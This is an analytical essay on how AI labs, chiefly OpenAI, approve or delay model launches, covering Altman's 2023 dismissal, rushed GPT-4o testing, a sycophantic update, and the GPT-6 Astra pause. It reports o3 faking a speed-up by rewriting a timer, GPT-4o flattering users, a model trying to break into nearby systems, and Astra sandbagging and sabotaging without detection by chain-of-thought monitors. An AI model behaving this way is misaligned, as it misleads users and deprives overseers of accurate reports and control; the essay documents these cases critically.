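At least one of those reports was apparently wrong. According to insiders' accounts in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The insiders also said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors about the test.

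A busy chief executive might honestly misremember which of three features a committee had cleared. But an honest mistake would have looked the same to the directors as a lie, and either would have left them believing that two features had passed a safety check when they hadn't. The India test was a different kind of failure. Microsoft helped to run the committee, so it presumably knew the test needed approval, but it went ahead anyway.

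Mira Murati described a later episode in sworn testimony. She said that while she was chief technology officer, Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's. According to AI Directory, she then made sure that the model went through the safety board anyway.

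The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, which came up when lawyers questioned Sutskever about the same incident in October 2025. He had included the incident in a memo to the outside directors, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati. His evidence adds little to Murati's, because he had heard the story from her and had never spoken to Kwon. He admitted he didn't know whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had been for or against that. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

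Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying, about a worse version of events, in which Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That principle seems right, but Schizer was assuming the lawyer's version was true, and Murati's account contradicts it if she did send the model to the committee.

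If Murati is right, the check worked because she didn't take Altman's word for it, and it took only one conversation with Kwon. Most builders could not have gone to the company's top lawyer, but a builder who hears that a model is exempt from review can at least ask who decided that and whether there is anything in writing.

Even when a model reached the committee, the committee's approval may not have meant much. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. So a builder in 2022 who relied on the Deployment Safety Board had reason to ask both whether it had seen the model and how well it could judge the model's safety.

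### The dismissal

Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became possible after several directors left in 2023. Toner said the discussions began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns.

The outside directors asked Ilya Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

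Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document ending Altman's employment on 16 November. They made Murati interim chief executive. The next day the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours.

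The directors gave almost no further explanation. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told them to explain the decision or resign within thirty minutes, or the executives would quit. By Sutskever's account, the executives also argued that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, which would go against its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of a nonprofit's purpose, but Toner was talking to people whose jobs were at stake, and Sutskever disagreed with her.

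Investors, including Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, also reportedly sought Altman's return. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was in doubt. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, so they could threaten to leave without risking unemployment.

On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. It defended Altman's dismissal in a statement, saying his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The next day employees sent the directors a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman unless the board resigned. They wrote that the way it had dismissed Altman had "undermined our mission and company". By one widely used count, 745 of 770 employees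 signed, or about 97%. Field puts the number above 750.

Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter. Sutskever also signed it, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

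### The case for Altman

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined it.

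WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the firm found the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the speed of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm also found no wrongdoing that would have required the board to fire him. Taylor and Summers relied on these findings in their reply to Toner, and added that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of working with him.

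Some of Altman's critics agree with part of this. Toner has rejected the rumour that a frightening technical advance led to the dismissal. Murati described her complaints as "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. In her view, the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

Some of what Sutskever said also helped Altman's defenders. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named several people the directors might want to speak to, but he knew of no discussion about contacting them. He had repeated claims about Altman's and Brockman's departures from earlier jobs without checking them with anyone involved.

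The directors had also quarrelled among themselves. A month before the dismissal, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. A defender of Altman could therefore see the dismissal as the end of a struggle for control of the board, in which the directors relied on untested evidence.

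Testifying under oath in May 2026, Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury.

This is a serious case against the way the board acted, but a weaker answer to the particular stories about safety approvals. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders can't tell what the lawyers concluded about the three enhancements or the India test. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, although Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. The finding that Altman's conduct did not *require* dismissal is compatible with his having misled the directors. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board had acted in good faith, according to Taylor's remarks in OODA Loop (2024).

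The distinction between trust and product safety can also mislead. Suppose a director hears that a committee has approved a feature and later learns that it hasn't. Even if the feature is harmless and she has no view on its safety, she has lost her reason to believe the next report. If that is why the directors dismissed Altman, WilmerHale was right that they weren't acting on fears about a product, but the lack of trust still affected their ability to judge whether products were safe.

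On 18 May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit found for OpenAI because he had sued after the statute of limitations ran out. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his board, so the verdict doesn't show which account of 2023 is right.

### Did the directors have the information they needed?

On the evidence so far, the outside directors did not decide the launches. ChatGPT is the clearest case, because two former directors have testified that the board had no advance notice, and the published reply doesn't deny it. The reports about the three enhancements and the India test are less certain because they rely on insiders' accounts in a book. In Labenz's story, the director had a warning but let the staff he was criticising persuade her to discount it.

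Whether Altman lied matters little for the role excuse. The directors couldn't have stopped a dangerous launch they didn't know about, whether he deceived them, was careless, or thought ChatGPT too minor to mention, or whether they were at fault for not asking. In each case premise 3, that the gatekeepers can recognise a dangerous launch and will stop it, was false of OpenAI's board in late 2022.

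Premise 4 is more favorable to the builders. An engineer working on GPT-4 at the time could see that OpenAI had a safety committee and a board that could dismiss the chief executive. She had no way of knowing what Altman told the directors in private. Her trust in the committee and the board may have been reasonable, though mistaken, unless she had noticed a release bypass the committee or heard that the directors were not being kept informed.

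That defence became much weaker on 17 November 2023, when the directors said publicly that Altman had not been candid with them. A builder didn't have to believe the accusation, but it came from the gatekeepers themselves and concerned the information their oversight depended on. A careful builder would at least have wanted to know whether it was true before relying on the board's oversight again.

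A builder at OpenAI who says that others decide launches now has better evidence than anyone had in 2022, because the Safety and Security Committee has firmer rights to information and has twice asked for a delay.

### The builders who signed

The staff letter is a separate problem for the excuse that others decide, which implies that builders have to accept whatever the gatekeepers choose. In November 2023 the board made the most important decision available to it, firing the CEO, and the builders helped reverse that decision by threatening to quit.

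It is hard to say how much the letter mattered compared with Microsoft, the investors and the executives. Murati told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. But a few hours later she texted a Microsoft executive that they were close to getting the board to resign, and mentioned that Sutskever had signed. The threat to quit also gave Microsoft's offer much of its force, since the offer was only useful to Altman if people would accept it.

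No single signature made a difference. If Ruth had been one of the 745 signers, the result would surely have been the same without her. This is the problem of many hands again, and it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the whole outcome. But she couldn't say she had no influence over the gatekeepers, because she would have joined a threat meant to make them resign.

Many signers had respectable reasons. The board had given them an accusation with no evidence, and the company seemed about to collapse. They also didn't know that Murati, whose name headed the letter, had supplied much of the material against Altman. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in its decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realize that "she was the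 wind". The staff were therefore judging the board on poor information, a problem the board had also faced in judging launches.

Some signed for the sake of safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the risks of advanced AI at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Others may have thought of the share sale, or of what colleagues would say if their names were missing. We can't tell from the letter which of these motives each signer had, and some may have had several.

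The crisis supports only limited conclusions about launches. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive and put everyone's job in doubt, whereas postponing a model by a month would threaten far less. Staff who rebelled against the dismissal might have accepted a delay without complaint, and employees have since written letters asking for more caution. The crisis is also not evidence against people who joined OpenAI later or work for other companies.

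It does weaken the excuse of a signer who keeps building and says, after a harmful launch, that the board should have stopped it. She helped force out directors who said they could not supervise the chief executive, and so had a small part in choosing their successors. That gave her more reason than most people to find out whether the new directors were any better able to supervise him. Campbell did consider the question and was concerned, after Altman's return, that the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they had replaced.

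## Launches that went ahead after short testing or internal warnings

Six months after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, the company launched GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak as well as write. The launch was its first big chance to apply an early version of its Preparedness Framework, and staff had one week to run the tests.

### One week for GPT-4o

In a July 2024 Washington Post story about that week, three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests because OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

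A representative of the preparedness team, which oversaw the tests, gave the Post a milder account. He said a week had been enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had begun dry runs a few weeks earlier and had lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

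The fallback plan deserves some credit. Gatekeepers who must choose between releasing a doubtful model and cancelling a launch have a strong reason to dismiss their doubts. With the plan in place, OpenAI would have lost some performance if the result had been bad, but it could still have held the party. Even the employees who complained about the schedule had expected the model to pass.

But the plan depended on the Safety Advisory Group recognising an alarming result. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. So even if the week was long enough to run the tests, it may have been too short for the group to think about the results.

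OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. The preparedness representative said of the experience, "Let's not do it again."

### From months to days

Less than a year later, on 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing times had fallen sharply. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from a current tester, who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

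The main example was o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Sources complained that the tests were incomplete as well as rushed. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models, or giving them extra training in subjects such as biology, to test how much they could help a determined attacker. The Financial Times found that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers had also worked on checkpoints, versions of a model from before the end of training. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

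OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The reply about automation is a fair answer to the headline. A computer can do in an afternoon what took people weeks in 2022, so the number of days alone doesn't show whether the tests were good enough. GPT-4 is also not a very good example to follow, because its six months of testing did not prevent the unapproved trial in India, and Helen Toner described the methods of the period as fairly slapdash.

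Automation doesn't resolve the other complaints, though. However fast the other tests run, nobody learns what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model unless someone fine-tunes it. And a company that is confident its checkpoints match the final model can rerun the automated tests on the final model, which should take little effort.

One outside tester's experience fell between the two accounts. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had three weeks with o3 before its release, more than the "days" the newspaper reported. For GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, METR had received a checkpoint only a week beforehand. In its three weeks of testing o3, METR caught it cheating in about 1–2% of test cases. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 once rewrote the timer so that the program only appeared fast.

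METR still thought the time was short. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had tested o3 with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably bring out better performance. Hurried testing is more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them, which matters when a company's rules depend on thresholds. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed o3 and placed it below the High threshold. If the tests underestimated the model, the group could have applied the rules correctly and still put o3 in the wrong category.

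### The update that flattered its users

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI published its own account of the decision. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

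The fault came from the stage of training that reinforces high-scoring answers. OpenAI's score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

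OpenAI ran four kinds of check before releasing the new model to everyone. Automated evaluations measured its mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Staff experts talked to it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who kept the old one.

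Automated evaluations of the new model looked good and A/B test users liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had only those impressions as grounds for holding back the update, and launched it because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this decision "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Staff called the update HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A team called Model Behavior did the vibe check, and one member said HH had felt off to them because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

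The two accounts disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. These accounts could both be true if the testers used the word among themselves but vaguer language in their formal report. The people deciding on the launch would then have received a weaker warning. If they also saw the Slack discussion, they knew about the problem and launched anyway.

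On either version, OpenAI misread the A/B test. People like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well when a company asks users which answers they prefer. A good result was therefore no evidence against sycophancy, and a jump in daily use might even have been a reason to suspect it. The thumbs-up signal in training had the same weakness, so the test rewarded the fault that training had introduced. Only the testers whose impressions OpenAI discounted were in a position to notice the problem.

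OpenAI could have tested properly for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published guide to how its models should behave, already included an instruction to avoid it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but none of that research was part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

Neither account names the person who approved HH. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by then the rate at which people returned to the chatbot had become an important measure of the product's success. Turley's team therefore had a stake in the same measure that supported a launch. This could have affected the decision even if everyone acted in good faith, because people easily trust evidence that they are succeeding.

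### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI finished rolling out the HH update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

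OpenAI's emergency rollback was quick, but the earlier version it restored, called GG, had problems of its own. OpenAI described GG's responses as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. Reverting to a version before GG would have lost the improvements in mathematics, science and coding that GG introduced in March.

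Restoring GG was therefore a second launch decision, and by then the gatekeepers knew that sycophancy was a real problem. Altman and other leaders had also been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Going back to the last version that worked is sensible in a hurry but harder to defend as a lasting choice, and OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

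OpenAI also changed its launch rules. Before April 2025, it had measured deception and hallucination (making things up) mostly to track progress, and had seldom used the results to block a launch. It now promised to treat such problems, along with personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned early trials with volunteers for some models, and promised to announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

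These are good rules, and the one about testers' impressions addresses what went wrong. But OpenAI did not give the testers a veto or name anyone who must be satisfied before a launch. The company committed as "we" to block launches, so a future tester who finds that a model feels off must still persuade somebody else, who may be under pressure to increase use. In October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that users were not connecting with the safer chatbot. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

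### What the lawsuits add

By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Raine died before OpenAI launched HH, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The family's case concerns GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024.

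The family's suit alleges that Altman brought the deadline forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI had done "a week of testing instead of months". Later complaints go further. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team", and Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the same allegation from the state's June 2026 suit.

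If this is true, it shows who decided, which the Washington Post had left open. So far, though, it is an allegation, and some of the supporting material is older than it looks. The Carrier complaint quotes an employee on the launch party, but those words come from the Post's anonymous source in 2024, so the newspaper and the complaint are relying on the same person.

The complaint also presents events in a misleading order. It quotes a warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", then Altman's promise to do better, and then says he rushed GPT-4o to market "instead". Jan Leike, a head of OpenAI's long-term safety research, wrote that warning when he resigned, days after the launch. It is good evidence of what a senior insider thought of the company that spring, but it cannot show that Altman broke his promise by launching GPT-4o, because he made the promise after the launch.

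It is also hard to connect the short testing to the deaths. The week that the Post described was for tests of catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons. Even six months of those tests would have revealed little about how GPT-4o treated a suicidal teenager. Tests of long conversations with vulnerable people would have helped. OpenAI said in a court filing that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Its lawyers add that the model directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he got round the warnings by disguising his intentions, The Decoder reports. Yet after the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which means a model could pass a thorough test made up of short conversations and still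 fail in a long one.

The family's more direct argument about the launch concerns a change OpenAI made to the model's guidelines shortly beforehand. The new guidelines said that in conversations about self-harm the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", but still forbade it to encourage or enable self-harm. Edelson calls the two rules contradictory. They are not strictly contradictory, since a counsellor is expected to follow both. But doing so is hard for a person, and a company that requires it of a model ought to have tested whether the model can do it.

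Outsiders may learn who overruled whom in May 2024 if legal action forces OpenAI to hand over its launch records. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). In October eight states sued, alleging that OpenAI had engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and then abused that trust. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

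### Gatekeepers who approved the problem itself

Meta's case is more troubling than OpenAI's. The people who approved GPT-4o and its update did not want a model that flattered or harmed users, but Meta's reviewers approved harmful behaviour in writing. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document setting out what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to hold romantic and "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they had been mistakes that contradicted its policies.

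A lack of time or information can't easily explain the approvals. The reviewers had the text, and they needed no technical skill to see what was wrong with it. Some may have skimmed it because it was more than 200 pages long. That would help explain the approvals, but it would also mean that a builder who relied on them was relying on people who hadn't read what they signed.

Builders at Meta would also struggle to claim that they trusted the reviewers. The document was a working guide for the people who built and trained the chatbots, so they could read the passages themselves. Even Delaware's lenient rule for company directors probably wouldn't protect someone who missed a problem this obvious.

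### A dispute over what the rules required

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*, OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had launched it without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, had taken effect the month before.

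Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The disputed safeguards were meant to stop a model from misbehaving on its own, for example by deceiving the people in charge of it. OpenAI said it needed them only if a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

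The company's reading has some logic, because a model that can hack but loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to do much harm on its own than one that can keep going for a week. If OpenAI always meant the rule to work this way, its only mistake was poor wording.

OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant, tested whether the model met the description, and then launched the model. At each step, the interpretation that allowed the launch was also the profitable one. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was clarifying its original intention or adopting a new one. Most builders can't either, unless they were present when the company wrote the framework or can see how it interpreted the clause for earlier models.

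This dispute is separate from the suit that California's attorney general brought against OpenAI in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on the attack on Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's internal testing, and relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53.

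### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. Google had promised governments that it would report on the safety of its major models. The company said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand.

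OpenAI did something similar in April, when it launched GPT-4.1 before publishing a safety report, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Both delays kept information from outsiders, but not necessarily from the companies' own gatekeepers. Google's may have had every test result in March. If so, a builder there could have relied on the gatekeepers as reasonably as if the model card had come out on the same day as the model.

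Even so, the label "experimental" deserves some suspicion. Members of the public were already using the model, and a flaw would have hurt them just as much with the label as without it. A company that waits until it drops the label to start its full procedure is starting it after the launch.

### Which condition failed

The cases have less in common than the headlines suggest.

| Case | Who approved it, as far as the public knows | Condition in most doubt |
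|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's leaders; lawsuits name Altman | Information, because the Safety Advisory Group had little time with the results |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI, after a review by the Safety Advisory Group | Information, because the tests may have underestimated the model |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI, with no individual named | Competence, because the deciders misread the A/B test; also independence |
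| Meta's chatbot guidelines | Legal, policy and engineering staff, and the chief ethicist | Competence, in the form of plain bad judgement |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI, with no individual named | Independence, because the company interpreted its own rule |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google, with no individual named | None that the late model card can establish |

Gatekeepers who have too little time to study test results are usually little better informed than if they had never received them. The gatekeepers for GPT-4o, for example, had the scorecard but few hours to study it.

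In each of these cases, the company could have stopped the launch. OpenAI withdrew HH within three days, which shows that someone there had the power to hold it back. But the people with doubts were not the people with that authority. The Model Behavior team noticed the problem and could only report it, while those who could act on the report preferred the numbers. A builder on that team has a fairly good excuse for HH, because she did what a builder can do to inform the people who decide. Her excuse will be weaker at the next launch if she again assumes that reporting a doubt is enough.

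Ruth could truthfully say that she did not decide any of the six cases. But her excuse also depends on gatekeepers recognising a dangerous launch and stopping it. HH and the Meta guidelines are clear counterexamples, since both companies later admitted the mistake. The other four cases are more debatable.

### Approvals that leave no trace

We can't tell from these cases how often gatekeepers fail like this, because failures are more likely to become public than sound decisions. The Post's sources were unhappy with the GPT-4o tests and feared retaliation for speaking. The Financial Times heard from people worried about deadlines. Lawyers file complaints for users who came to harm, and have no reason to mention the ones who didn't. Companies do sometimes publicise their caution, as OpenAI did when it paused training over Astra, but when a committee spends a month on a model and correctly finds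 it safe, the decision usually goes unreported.

A builder could reasonably say that six bad stories, out of the hundreds of models and updates these companies have released, are compatible with a very good record. The total number of releases is rarely public, but OpenAI disclosed in its account of the sycophancy affair that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since launch. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" them were too sycophantic. Two out of five is a bad rate, but it covers only one product in one year, during a period when something had gone wrong.

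The history of GG also suggests that counting scandals can make the people who approve launches look better than they are. OpenAI launched GG in March 2025 with no public outcry, and for a month it would have looked to outsiders like one of the sound approvals that the press ignores. Altman acknowledged the flaw in GG only because the next update was so much worse that users noticed.

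## Launches that were delayed or cancelled

The best evidence for Ruth's excuse is that gatekeepers have sometimes said no to a launch. Quiet refusals rarely make the news, but in 2026 one gatekeeper described his committee's delays under oath, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced several others.

### Two requests for delay

On 12 May 2026 Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, its requests for information before its final review had ended up delaying a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

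The delays matter because the SSC, which Kolter said had asked for them and got them, is outside OpenAI's management. Its requests for data may be more encouraging still, because OpenAI apparently had to wait until the committee had the evidence it wanted. Before the GPT-4o launch, the Safety Advisory Group had very little time to study the test results.

The committee isn't completely separate from the business, though. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that every nonprofit director except Kolter was also a director of the corporation. When the other committee members vote for a delay, they are therefore delaying a product of a company they help run.

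The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the delays may have been too short to be worth arguing about. If the SSC asked for three more days and got them, Ruth would learn little about how management would respond to a request for three months just before a share sale. Four months after the testimony, *Not For Private Gain* still contained no details of when the committee had used its powers or why.

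Outsiders can't even match the two requests to known delays. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first model with published weights since GPT-2 to allow more safety tests. "We are not yet sure how long it will take us," he wrote, according to The Decoder (2025). Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, gave a good reason for caution when he said the company couldn't withdraw this model after release. The SSC may have requested that delay, or Altman may have decided on it alone.

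### The pause before GPT-6 Astra

The best-documented delay began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, its next major model. A model has Critical capability for cyberattacks if, without human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its latest tests and expert assessments had led it to this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, on top of the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

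OpenAI's own tests led to the pause, and the company judged the results against a threshold it had written down in advance. The announcement attributes the conclusion to "we", so the public doesn't know which executive approved the pause or whether the SSC took part. The government did not order the pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

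OpenAI wrote that pausing meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as whatever it monitored. But several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have followed without a pause. If Freedman is right, builders influenced the decision just by being willing to leave.

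Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, thought the pause was a positive sign. She believed companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was ready

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical capability. During testing, the model had found new flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also says that the company had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also set traps to see whether a model would break into nearby systems instead of solving the task it had been given. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra never did.

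OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Access to the most advanced hacking abilities remained limited to a small group of testers.

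If a gatekeeper should hold a dangerous model until builders have made it safer, this looks like a success. The weakness, which Not For Private Gain criticised, is that OpenAI had not first updated its Preparedness Framework for Critical models. OpenAI had a written rule for when to slow down but none for when it could safely launch, so it set the standard for release while trying to meet it.

In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made a similar criticism of the August slowdown. "Pacing buys time, not safety," she said, adding that companies could not improvise a good strategy in a crisis. Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI thought the new measures, if OpenAI implemented them well, were probably enough to keep the current generation of AI agents from causing harm. Improvised safeguards can work,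 but a builder has less reason to trust them before anyone has seen them work.

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and this safeguard had also become weaker. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

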